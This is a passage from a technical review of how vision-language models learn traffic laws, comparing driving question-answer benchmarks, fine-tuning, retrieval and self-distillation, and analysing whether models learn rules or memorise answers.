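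Whether this is a defect depends on what the model is for. The prompt has GPT-4 ask which interactions *will* happen, and for a forecast the observed behaviour is the right answer. If another driver is about to push in, a car needs to expect it, whoever has priority. Motion-LLaVA, the model that Li and colleagues train on the corpus, does not receive the later moment and has to predict it. The labels become a problem when a model uses them to plan its own path, because it then learns to yield where recorded drivers yielded and to go where they went. It is still imitating those drivers, but from verbal descriptions of what they did. Separate questions about what the law required and what the drivers did would distinguish the rule from the behaviour, and scenes in which the answers differed would be especially useful for teaching the rule.

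### Scenes whose answer depends on the country

*GeoDrive-Bench* also starts from recorded scenes, but it uses differences between countries to identify questions that involve a local rule. Its images come from six public driving datasets, one each from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The developers defined 13 kinds of traffic situation in which these countries differ, using Wikipedia's accounts of traffic regulations and earlier research on driving across cultures. For each situation and country, their "handbook" gives a short scene description, the governing rule and the action expected of the driver.

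Searching six datasets for these situations takes two steps. An object detector first looks for things that the handbook mentions, such as a stop line or a turn arrow. This finds far too many scenes, so a large vision-language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, then ranks the candidates. It receives the country's name, the handbook entry and the expected action, none of which the tested models receive. The extra information makes the search more reliable, but it may also lead the model to judge too readily that a scene fits.

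Qwen3-VL next extracts the facts a rule could depend on: the road layout, the signs and signals, the other road users and any conflict between their paths. The question and its four options come from these facts and the country's rules. The wrong options include actions that would be correct in another country. The question doesn't name the country, so the tested model has to infer it from number plates, signs or road markings.

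The developers then apply a counterfactual filter. They hold the scene fixed, replace the country's rule with those of other countries, and keep the question only if the correct answer changes. For example, a driver in the United States who wants to turn right at a red light may usually go after stopping if the way is clear. In Japan the driver would have to wait, so the filter keeps the question. If a pedestrian is on the crossing in front of the car, the driver has to wait in both countries, so the filter removes the question. This filter and basic quality checks reduced about 17,000 candidate questions to about 5,800.

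The method is a good way to remove questions that a model could answer with general caution. However, when one country's rule replaces another's, the answer can change because the manoeuvre is different, and not only because the law is. Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, and the counterpart of an American right turn on red would be a left turn.

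The filter also can't show that the original answer is correct. To check the answers, experts reviewed a random 10% of the questions, and the developers adjusted a prompt for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 until its verdicts matched the experts' in 91% of cases. Agreement may be lower on the remaining questions, because the developers measured it on the same sample they used to adjust the prompt. Claude then checked the full set. It marked 84.5% of the reviewed questions as correct, 11.0% as incorrect and 4.3% as ambiguous. The most common fault was a misjudged traffic light or signal, which accounted for 42% of failures. The final benchmark has 5,053 questions.

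A situation could qualify for the handbook because the countries differ in their laws, in how strictly the police enforce a rule, or in how far drivers usually comply. The developers name pedestrian crossings and bus lanes as examples. If two countries both require drivers to stop for pedestrians but drivers in one of them rarely do, a question about that crossing can pass the filter although the law is the same, and its marked answer might then describe a local habit rather than the law.

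### How the two routes compare

| Corpus | Images | Movement | Origin of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveQA (pictures) | Mostly simulated | None | The sign or cars that the program placed |
| DriveCombo | Simulated | Invented to suit the rule | The rule behind the scene |
| WOMD-Reasoning | Simulated from recorded tracks | Real | GPT-4's reading of the scene and the next three seconds |
| *GeoDrive-Bench* | Real | Real | The handbook and a vision-language model's reading of the scene |

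Recorded scenes are somewhat more realistic than simulated ones. Li and colleagues have no raw camera images, so they replay the recorded tracks in another simulator, MetaDrive, to produce a front view and a view from above. The cars in these images move as real cars did, but the street around them is artificial. Simulated signs also appear to be easier to recognise than real ones. GPT-4o recognised about 94% to 95% of the signs in DriveQA's simulated images, depending on the type of sign, but scored 84.73% on a set of 1,303 Mapillary photographs, which include partly hidden and badly lit signs. GPT-4o had no training on DriveQA, so the drop doesn't come from having learned the simulator's style. The photographs may also contain a harder mix of signs.

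Building scenes is much better for rare rules. DriveQA includes signs for golf carts and tractor crossings, while the questions in WOMD-Reasoning can cover only what its program describes, which is mainly lanes, lights, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps. Its road users are vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, so an ambulance on an emergency call would appear as an ordinary vehicle, and the questions would miss the duty to make way for it. Simulated scenes have gaps too: DriveQA's pictures leave out emergency vehicles, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's stock of objects limits the scenes they can make.

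How certain a label is depends on where errors can enter. When a program places a sign and asks about it, the label is as reliable as the program. DriveCombo builds its scenes in four steps, which leaves more room for error. If each step preserved the condition that triggers the rule 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 81% of the final scenes would still show it. With recorded scenes, a person or program has to decide afterwards which rule applied, often without the deciding fact, such as who stopped first, and careful question writing can't recover that fact.

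In a built scene, a researcher can also move the other car to the opposite side of the all-way stop, which isn't possible with a recording. DriveCombo's scenes are files that a simulator can run, so a researcher can let a driving model drive in the same scene and see whether it waits.

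## Training on the questions, or looking the rule up while driving

Researchers usually fine-tune a model on the question-answer corpus, which stores the rules in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The alternative is retrieval, which keeps the rule text outside the model. A search program finds the relevant passage at run time and adds it to the model's input.

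### What the training corrects

A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the tokens of the marked answer become more probable. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a scene x, a question q and a marked answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ, the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer:

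L(θ) = −log π_θ(a | x, q) = −Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | x, q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the probabilities the model assigns. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) gives the same loss for training a model on written solutions. Suppose the marked answer to a question about an all-way stop is the single token "C". The loss is 1.39 if the model assigns C a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if training raises that probability to 0.90.

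The formula has no term for the driven path. Two models that give C the same probability have the same loss, even if one would wait at the stop line and the other would drive into the junction. Training on it can therefore affect driving only through shared weights or generated text. If a model uses some of the same weights to answer questions and to plan its path, a change that improves its answers also alters its path, for better or worse. If the model writes the rule or a manoeuvre before it plans, the path can depend on that text. A planner that shares no weights with the language model and receives none of its text will drive as before.

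If the corpus marks a wrong option as correct, training still makes that option more probable. In the handbook part of IDKB, the marked answer is the handbook passage itself, so training teaches the model to recite the rule rather than apply it.

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so Wei and colleagues use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps each large table of weights, W, fixed and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. For example, if W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have about 131,000 weights in total, or 0.8% as many as W.

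### Answering questions about motion

Li and colleagues train a model called Motion-LLaVA on WOMD-Reasoning. It builds on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. In LLaVA, an image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. Li and colleagues replace the image encoder with one from MultiPath++, a motion predictor. The new encoder takes the recorded movements of road users as input, so the model doesn't have to work out distances and speeds from a picture. In the prompt, each road user's encoded motion follows a label such as "Agent #0", so a question can refer to that road user.

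LLaVA's usual training leaves the image encoder unchanged, but Li and colleagues train all parts of Motion-LLaVA together. Training the encoder too raised the share of its answers to factual questions that were accurate to within one metre from 2.3% to 56.2%.

Training on new material can make a model lose existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, Li and colleagues train on all types of question at once and mix in a few questions unrelated to the driving scene.

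In use, Motion-LLaVA first answers factual questions about the map and the road users. Its answers then go into the prompt for questions about who will yield and what the car intends to do. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers from 0 to 10. Answering the factual questions first raised the average for the later questions only from 6.59 to 6.76. When Li and colleagues supplied correct facts instead, the average rose to 7.64, which suggests that many mistakes about who yields come from mistakes about the scene.

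Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference. Given a drawing of the scene from above, the original LLaVA scored 0.91 on these questions. It scored 6.14 after fine-tuning on such drawings, compared with 6.76 for Motion-LLaVA. But GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, so a high grade shows agreement with GPT-4's account of the interaction, not necessarily with the law.

### Training without marked answers

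*GeoDrive-Bench* introduces a method called DriveOPD, which trains a model on the text of a handbook without using any marked answers. The same vision-language model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the handbook and the student doesn't. Training has five steps:

1. The developers make two copies of the model. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and only the student's change.
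2. The student receives a scene x and a question q, and writes an answer y with its reasoning.
3. The teacher receives the same scene and question, along with the handbook r for the country where the scene was recorded. The developers replace the country's name with "this country", so that the teacher's advantage comes from the rules and not from the name.
4. The teacher does not write its own answer. For each token in the student's answer, it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to every possible token at that point.
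5. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities over the n tokens of the student's answer:

L = (1/n) Σₜ KL( π_teacher(· | x, q, r, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_student(· | x, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and s, it is the sum of p·log(p/s) over all possible tokens. Suppose the image shows a Japanese stop sign, a red triangle pointing down, like a yield sign in many other countries. The student might give "yield" a probability of 0.8 and "stop" 0.2, while the teacher, which has the handbook, gives "yield" 0.1 and "stop" 0.9. The divergence is then 0.9·log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 0.2 for "yield" and 0.8 for "stop",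 the divergence falls to about 0.04.

The general method is on-policy self-distillation. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself, as *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) explains. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model instead learns to continue a correct answer that someone else wrote, so it gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the method works because a model can sometimes judge a text better than it can write one without help.

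It's less clear what the student learns from the teacher. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that the teacher's extra information switches the student's way of thinking. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* argues that this information needn't be verified. If that also held for traffic rules, a student might improve even when its teacher had the wrong handbook.

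DriveOPD's results suggest that its students do learn some rules. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 16.4% to 97.2% on perception questions about Japan, while its score on the American ones fell from 97.0% to 95.9%. A general change in how the model reasons would be unlikely to produce such an uneven result. But the knowledge may be narrow, because a few facts about Japanese signs might explain much of the gain on the Japanese questions. The published percentages imply that about 495 of the 5,053 questions are in this group, which would account for about 8 of the 18 percentage points that the model gained overall.

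The developers trained the student on the same 5,053 questions they tested it on. The training loss did not use the marked answers, so the student could not simply copy them, but it had practised on every scene and question in the test. Its overall score, which rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, is therefore not a held-out test result.

### Looking up the rule and checking each action

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, describe a retrieval system called DriveReg. For Boston, its documents include the city's traffic rules, the Massachusetts General Laws, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten common driving norms. It works as follows:

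1. A vision-language model describes the scene from the camera images and writes a short search query. It pays particular attention to whatever matters for the car's route, such as a left turn.
2. A search program compares the query with every paragraph in the documents and picks up to five with the closest meaning. It then splits these into sentences and picks the closest ones.
3. A language model decides which of the retrieved rules apply, and separates legal requirements from safety advice.
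4. For each action the car could take, the language model gives one yes-or-no answer on whether it is legal and another on whether it is safe. DriveReg keeps only the actions that pass both checks.

This connects the rule to driving more directly than the fine-tuning loss does, because DriveReg can rule out an illegal action before the car takes it. But the actions are coarse. A car going straight ahead can only continue at its current speed, accelerate or slow down. At the all-way stop, the system could reject accelerating into the junction, but the published list has no action for a car that has stopped at the line and needs to stay there. A separate planner would also have to turn the chosen action into a path.

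Cai and colleagues tested the system on 360 written scenarios, 120 each for Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. In each city, 20 were hard cases with unusual local rules or at least three rules that applied at once, such as a school bus at a junction with broken traffic lights. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the full system, which uses it, correctly judged whether an action was legal.

| System | Normal cases | Hard cases |
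|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved rules | 93% | 95% |
| Full DriveReg system | 98% | 99% |

Retrieved rules also helped the other four models that Cai and colleagues tested, adding 1 to 5 percentage points in normal cases and 7 to 12 in hard ones. Models seem to learn common rules from their general training but often miss local ones, such as Boston's requirement to keep to the right lane except when passing or preparing to turn left. Since each answer is yes or no, a model guessing at random would be right half the time.

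On 140 real scenes, the system's accuracy on legality was 94% in Boston, 95% in Los Angeles and 91% in Singapore, compared with 86%, 91% and 84% for GPT-4o alone. Some of the remaining errors came from misreading the images, such as mistaking a solid line for a broken one. Retrieval can't correct these errors and may make them worse by finding the rule for the wrong line.

Cai and colleagues also ran DriveReg in a car in Los Angeles while a human drove, so its decisions didn't affect the car. Each decision took about two seconds with a full explanation and about one second without. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in two seconds. A two-second delay may be short enough for planning a lane change, but it's too long for responding to a light that turns yellow just ahead.

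### How much training and retrieval improve the answers

Wei and colleagues tested several models on DriveQA's written questions, adding one kind of help at a time. They first asked for step-by-step reasoning, then added passages retrieved from the 51 handbooks, and finally fine-tuned the models as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Alone | With reasoning | Retrieval added | Fine-tuning added |
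|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 71.0 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 55.9 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 50.9 | 48.9 | 64.2 | 82.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8B | 69.8 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy more than retrieval did for every model except Phi-3.5-mini. For Llama 3.1, retrieval added less than 5 percentage points and fine-tuning added almost 27. However, Wei and colleagues don't report results for fine-tuning alone, so it's unclear from the table how much a fine-tuned model still needs the retrieved passages. Fine-tuning can teach a model the style of the questions as well as the rules. Ma and colleagues also compare reasoning, retrieval and fine-tuning on DriveCombo.

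Questions about speed and distance limits remained difficult even with all three kinds of help. Retrieved passages raised the score on these questions by 5 to 16 percentage points for four of the models, but Llama 3.1 stayed at 55.4%. After fine-tuning, all five models scored between 62% and 73%. This may be partly because the prompts don't name the state, so a search through 51 handbooks can easily return another state's limit.

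A fine-tuned model may also make poorer use of retrieved text. Wei and colleagues measured how closely the models' explanations matched the reference explanations in DriveQA. Before fine-tuning, retrieval improved the match for four of the five models. Afterwards, it clearly worsened the match for three and made little difference for the other two. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning interferes with retrieval. Alternatively, a fine-tuned model may already reproduce the style of the reference explanations, and handbook passages may make it write less like them.

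On DriveQA's picture questions, fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of four small vision-language models from 21–42% to 70–87%. The best, Mini-InternVL, beat GPT-4o, which scored 75% without this training. Mini-InternVL still had difficulty with crossroads seen from a driver's viewpoint, where its accuracy rose from 26% to 74%.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned four vision-language models on all of IDKB's handbook text and on 90% of its exam and road-sign questions, and tested them on the remaining 10%. The table gives their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4o for comparison.

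| Model | Exam questions, before → after | Road signs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-chat | 11% → 40% | 47% → 70% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 14% → 42% | 58% → 85% |
| XComposer2 | 14% → 51% | 62% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 10% → 48% | 45% → 68% |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 53% | 87% |

Before training, the models scored 10% to 14% on the exam questions, which is worse than guessing among four options. Part of the problem was the answer format. DeepSeek-VL used the required format only 47% of the time, so some of its improvement may come from learning how to answer. But XComposer2 already used the right format 91% of the time and still improved from 14% to 51%, so format can't explain all of the improvement. Even after training, three of the four models got more than half of the exam questions wrong.

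*GeoDrive-Bench* allows a closer comparison between supplying the rule and training on it. It reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.9% alone, 70.3% when given the relevant rule and 75.7% after DriveOPD, without the rule. Differences between the prompts make it unclear whether training beats looking the rule up. The model reasoned step by step when it received the rule, whereas the other two scores come from prompts that asked only for the letter of the answer. The next table separates the two kinds of prompt and adds InternVL3-8B, another open model.

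| Model and prompt | No rule | Rule supplied | After DriveOPD, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, letter only | 57.9% | not tested | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step by step | 51.8% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| InternVL3-8B, letter only | 61.0% | not tested | 77.3% |
| InternVL3-8B, step by step | 57.4% | 77.2% | 77.1% |

DriveOPD and supplying the rule give similar results with step-by-step prompts. Reasoning lowers the accuracy of both models when they have no rule to reason from, so the letter-only prompt gives DriveOPD an advantage. But the developers picked the right rule for each question in advance, while a real retrieval system would have to find it and might find the wrong one.

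*PersonaDrive* (2026) compares retrieval and fine-tuning in a closed-loop test. The system retrieves recordings of driving in similar scenes, and its driving score was 4.6% higher than that of SimLingo, the model it builds on. Fine-tuning SimLingo on the same routes without retrieval did not account for the gain. But the recordings are examples of driving, not rules, so the result doesn't show that retrieving a statute would also improve driving.

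### When the law changes or the car crosses a border

Suppose a city bans right turns on red from 1 January. With retrieval, someone adds the new ordinance to the documents, and the next search can find it without any change to the model. But the state handbook may still allow right turns on red after stopping. A system like DriveReg searches both documents and may retrieve both passages, and the language model then has to give the local ban priority. Old versions of a law cause the same problem if nobody removes them.

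A fine-tuned model needs more work when a rule changes, because someone has to find and correct every question that teaches the old rule, including rewordings, and then train the model again. The training takes fairly little computing. Li and colleagues trained Motion-LLaVA in about a day on two graphics processors, and a DriveOPD run takes six to eight hours on four. It's harder to make sure afterwards that the model no longer follows the old rule and that its other answers haven't become worse.

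DriveOPD makes such an update easier because nobody has to rewrite the answers. The developers can change the handbook and retrain the student, and the teacher's probabilities will reflect the new rule. But they still need scenes and questions that the new rule applies to. If no training question involves a right turn on red, the student won't learn about the ban.

Crossing a border changes many rules at once. A real car can normally get its location from satellite navigation and could use it to choose the right set of documents for retrieval, whereas a model tested on *GeoDrive-Bench* has to infer the country from what it sees. Fine-tuned models could also be switched by country if they were trained with LoRA. Since LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, a developer could store a separate pair of small tables for each country and switch between them at the border.

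Without such a switch, a model trained on one country's rules may do poorly in another. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) describes language models trained on generated questions about the German traffic code. Performance varied when the developers tested these models on Austrian and Irish driving rules without further training. The developers advise against using them outside German traffic law without further checks.

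Retrieval works in different countries only if it finds the rule for the correct manoeuvre. Cai and colleagues give the example of a car in Singapore turning right at a red light. DriveReg correctly classified this as illegal, and they note that American law often permits it. But cars in Singapore drive on the left, so the comparable American manoeuvre is a left turn.

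## Whether models learn the rules or memorise the answers

Fine-tuning raises a model's score on questions about the traffic code, but a model can reach a correct answer without using the rule. Suppose a northbound driver and a westbound driver reach an all-way stop at the same moment, and the question asks the northbound driver who goes first. The westbound car is on the right, so the answer is "the other driver". A model might give that answer for any of these reasons:

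- It recalls the item, because the question or a close copy was in its training data.
- It exploits a pattern. In most questions of this kind the marked answer has the driver waiting, so it picks the option in which the driver waits.
- It applies the rule, by working out that the other car is on the right and therefore has priority.

If the other car heads east instead, a model that relies on recall or the waiting pattern will still answer "the other driver", and only a model that applies the rule will give the new answer.

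*Logic-RL* (2025), a study of language models trained on logic puzzles, scores memorisation as Acc × (1 − CR). Acc is the model's accuracy on the puzzles it trained on. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change that keeps the principle and the difficulty the same. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of the 100 all-way-stop questions it trained on, and 54 of those 90 after someone moves the other car to the opposite side. CR is then 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the model still answered 81 of the 90 correctly, the score would be 0.09.

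Moving the car prevents a model from answering by recalling the exact text or by relying on the waiting pattern, whereas rewording the question prevents only the recall.

### What each held-out test excludes

A held-out test is evidence that a model has learned a rule only if the model could not answer correctly without the rule. The table orders these tests from weakest to strongest.

| What is new in the test | What a good score excludes | What could still explain it |
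|---|---|---|
| The wording | Recall of the exact text | Recall of the same answer under different words |
| The scene | Recall of a particular picture or situation | A link between a familiar cue, such as a sign's colour, and an answer |
| The combination of rules | A stored answer for each combination | Practice on each rule separately, plus a habit for choosing between them |
| The rule | Practice on questions about that rule | Knowledge from the model's original training |
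| The jurisdiction | Reliance on one country's signs and priorities | Knowledge from the model's original training |

Traffic rules are conventions, so no model could deduce that the driver on the left yields. A fair test of a new rule therefore supplies the rule as text, in training or in the prompt, but no practice questions about it. It's also hard to be sure that a rule is new to a model because, as Wei and colleagues point out, training data from the open web may already include driving handbooks and theory tests.

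IDKB may test models on reworded versions of questions they were trained on. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the parts of each exam question three times, and later kept 10% of the questions for testing. If each question exists in four versions and the split ignores which versions belong together, the chance that a test question's other three versions are all in the test set too is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Almost every test question would then have a reworded copy in the training data. Keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split would avoid this. The fine-tuned models still got only 40% to 51% of the exam questions right, which doesn't suggest much successful recall.

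In WOMD-Reasoning, Li and colleagues trained Motion-LLaVA on about 52,000 scenes and tested it on roughly 1,000 questions drawn from 11,000 new scenes. The new scenes involve the same rules as the training scenes, mainly about traffic lights and stop signs.

For DriveCombo, Ma and colleagues put all the atomic rules and 80% of the questions into the training set and tested on the other 20%, or about 14,000 questions. The test therefore has new questions about known rules. The researchers don't say whether they kept all questions about the same pair of rules in the same set. If one pair produced several questions, some could easily be in the training set and others in the test set, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can combine rules in new ways.

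DriveOPD's result should not be included in this ranking, because its student practised on the test questions. *GeoDrive-Bench* argues in its appendix that practice without the marked answers is not leakage in the usual sense. But the teacher, which has the handbook, in effect supplies its own answers. InternVL3-8B scores about 77% on the benchmark with a full handbook in its prompt, and its DriveOPD version scores 77% without one. The student could have reached this score by learning the rules or by memorising what its teacher preferred on each question. Training went through every question only once, which makes memorisation less likely. Testing the student on a fifth of each country's scenes, held back from training, would be a simple way to find out.

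### Answering without the picture

The clearest sign that models use patterns comes from tests that withhold information they should need. *GeoDrive-Bench* removed the images and told the models to answer from general knowledge, both without any rule and with the relevant rule in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. LLaVA-1.6 dates from 2024 and the other models from 2025.

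| Model | Image, no rule | No image, no rule | Image and rule | Rule, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 60.1 | 45.5 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 77.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 47.2 | 77.7 | 64.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2 | 40.5 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Without the image, the three stronger models keep around 60% of their advantage over guessing, and LLaVA-1.6 keeps nearly all of it. This is surprising because the benchmark's filter kept only questions whose answer depends on the country, and a model without the image cannot see the signs or number plates that would identify the country.

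The developers suggest that models often choose a cautious action, such as slowing or yielding, and that this is often right. According to the benchmark's handbook, turning at a red light is normally forbidden in the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and India, and often allowed in the United States and China. A cautious model that always answers "wait" would therefore be right in four of the six countries.

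InternVL3-8B scores higher with the rule in the prompt and no image (65.5%) than with the image and no rule (61.0%). So for many questions, the model can find the answer by matching the options to the rule text, which is closer to reading comprehension than to applying a rule to a scene. The image still adds 6 to 13 percentage points for the stronger models. When these models had no rule, blurring the images lowered their scores by only 2 to 3 points, so fine details such as the lettering on a sign seem to affect few of their answers.

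The published results cover only models without DriveOPD training. If the test were repeated on the trained students and one kept most of its improvement on Japanese signs without seeing the signs, that student would have learned the questions rather than the signs.

Wrong options can also give answers away, but the fall in GPT-4o's (2024) score from 92.0% to 78.9% on DriveQA's difficult text questions is weak evidence of this. Wei and colleagues use the average over the whole test as the starting score, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of giving the same questions more plausible wrong options. GPT-4o also had retrieved handbook passages when it scored 92.0%, whereas Llama 3.1 had no help for its starting score. The fall on road signs is better evidence because Wei and colleagues controlled the choice of wrong options there. Neither model had trained on DriveQA, so these drops are little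 evidence of whether models memorise the corpus.

### Scoring written answers

Memorised phrasing is a bigger problem when the answers are sentences. Researchers often score these with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "Surrounding agent #0 will yield to the ego agent" and the model writes "Surrounding agent #0 will not yield to the ego agent". The model's answer means the opposite of the reference, but its ten words include all nine reference words in order. Precision is therefore 0.9, recall is 1, and the usual average of the two is 0.95.

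Li and colleagues measured how high answers can score on style alone. They randomly assigned the correct answers in their test set to the wrong questions. The table compares these shuffled answers with the models' answers on questions about interactions and intentions. The last column is GPT-4's grade from 0 to 10.

| Answers | ROUGE-L | GPT-4's grade |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA without fine-tuning | 0.262 | 0.91 |
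| Shuffled correct answers | 0.479 | 1.87 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | 0.596 | 6.14 |
| Motion-LLaVA | 0.614 | 6.76 |

Over all question types, the shuffled answers score 0.481 on ROUGE-L. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.262 to 0.614, so shuffled answers achieve about 60% of that gain without responding to the question. Li and colleagues' conclusion that wrong answers with the right structure can't cheat their metrics is therefore too generous to ROUGE-L. On GPT-4's grade, shuffled answers achieve only 16% of the gain, so that grade is much better evidence that Motion-LLaVA learned something about the scenes.

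The explanations in DriveQA need the same kind of baseline. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5-mini chose the right option more often, but their explanations matched the reference explanations less closely on BLEU, another measure of word overlap. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted. Without retrieved passages, however, the same explanations matched more closely on ROUGE-L. Scores for shuffled explanations would help to show whether either change in overlap is meaningful.

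### Supplying a rule that doesn't apply

A model that understands a rule should recognise when that rule is irrelevant to the scene. To test this, *GeoDrive-Bench* replaced the relevant rule in the prompt with one from an unrelated section of the same country's handbook. Accuracy fell sharply, with InternVL3-8B dropping from 88% to 63% on questions about what a sign or signal means. The paper concludes that models treat a supplied rule as authoritative without checking it against the scene.

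The drop doesn't show this, because the prompt with the irrelevant rule also lacks the correct one. A fairer comparison is with a prompt that contains no rule. The developers report the irrelevant-rule results only by question type, so the overall scores in the middle column are approximate averages, weighted by the number of questions of each type. All the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning.

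| Model | No rule | Irrelevant rule | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 58.5% | about 57% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4% | about 57% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.5% | about 58% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after DriveOPD | 68.4% | about 66% | 71.6% |
| InternVL3-8B after DriveOPD | 77.1% | about 75% | 78.6% |

The untrained models score about the same with an irrelevant rule as with no rule, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores higher, so most of the drop comes from losing the correct rule. The irrelevant text may still have changed some answers, but the totals don't show how many.

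After DriveOPD, the models' scores barely depend on the rule in the prompt. The developers take this as a sign that the models have absorbed the rules, but it would also happen if the models had memorised the answers to these 5,053 questions.

A stricter test would give the model a rule that covers the situation but leads to a different answer, such as the American rule on turning at a red light for a scene in Japan, and count how often the model follows it. The model should ignore the rule if a search program has returned the wrong country's handbook, but follow it if the law has just changed and the prompt contains the new version.

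### From simulated signs to real ones

DriveQA tests models on new scenes. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 on its simulated images, then tested them on the Mapillary street photographs, which show 166 types of sign. The table's figures for simulated signs are simple averages over DriveQA's four sign categories.

| Model | Simulated signs, before → after | Real photographs, before → after |
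|---|---|---|
| Mini-InternVL, 2B | 58% → 93% | 57% → 69% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 23% → 78% | 41% → 52% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 44% → 87% | 53% → 58% |
| VILA-1.5, 8B | 24% → 89% | 34% → 61% |

All four models improved on real photographs, so they can't simply have memorised simulated pictures. But they improved much less than they did on simulated signs. LLaVA-1.6 gained 43 percentage points in simulation and less than 5 on photographs. VILA-1.5 kept the largest share of its gain on photographs, about two-fifths.

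Some of the improvement may not come from learning the signs. LLaVA-1.5 and VILA-1.5 started at about the level of guessing on the simulated signs, which Wei and colleagues attribute partly to biases in how such models answer. Training could have removed a preference for a certain letter, which would help on any multiple-choice test. Mini-InternVL's improvement is better evidence of learning because the model already scored well above guessing on both sets before training.

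The photographs test whether a model recognises a familiar kind of sign in a new picture, not whether it can use a rule it has never practised. A model that names a "no entry" sign correctly might still drive into the road behind it.

### From one rule to several

DriveCombo compares models' accuracy on single rules (Level 1), compatible pairs (Levels 2 to 4) and conflicting pairs (Level 5). Ma and colleagues published these results in 2026, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly from images.

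| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 43.1 |
| GLM-4.5V, 106B | 80.4 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.5 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 55.4 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning and retrieval | 75.8 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 59.7 | 40.9 |
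| The same, with fine-tuning added | 90.3 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 60.2 |

The human drivers scored above 98% on samples from every level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions but has no visible advantage, since GPT-5 Pro scores slightly higher throughout.

The decline from Level 1 to Level 4 is roughly what we would expect if a model applied each rule separately. If GPT-5 Pro applies one rule correctly 87% of the time, and its mistakes on two rules are independent, it will get both right 76% of the time (0.87 × 0.87). Its scores on compatible pairs range from 70% to 84%. This comparison does not account for lucky guesses or differences in difficulty, but it suggests that combining compatible rules is not much harder than applying each one separately.

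At Level 5, GPT-5 Pro's accuracy falls by another 26 points, and the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, scores 25.1%, no better than guessing. Poor vision explains little of this, because GPT-5 Pro reaches only 47.4% when it reads a description of the scene instead. The writer of the questions had instructions to make the right answer "counterintuitive but reasonable", and that answer follows Ma and colleagues' own order of priority. A model that has never encountered that order has to guess parts of it, so a low score may reflect disagreement with the benchmark as well as failure to reason about the law.

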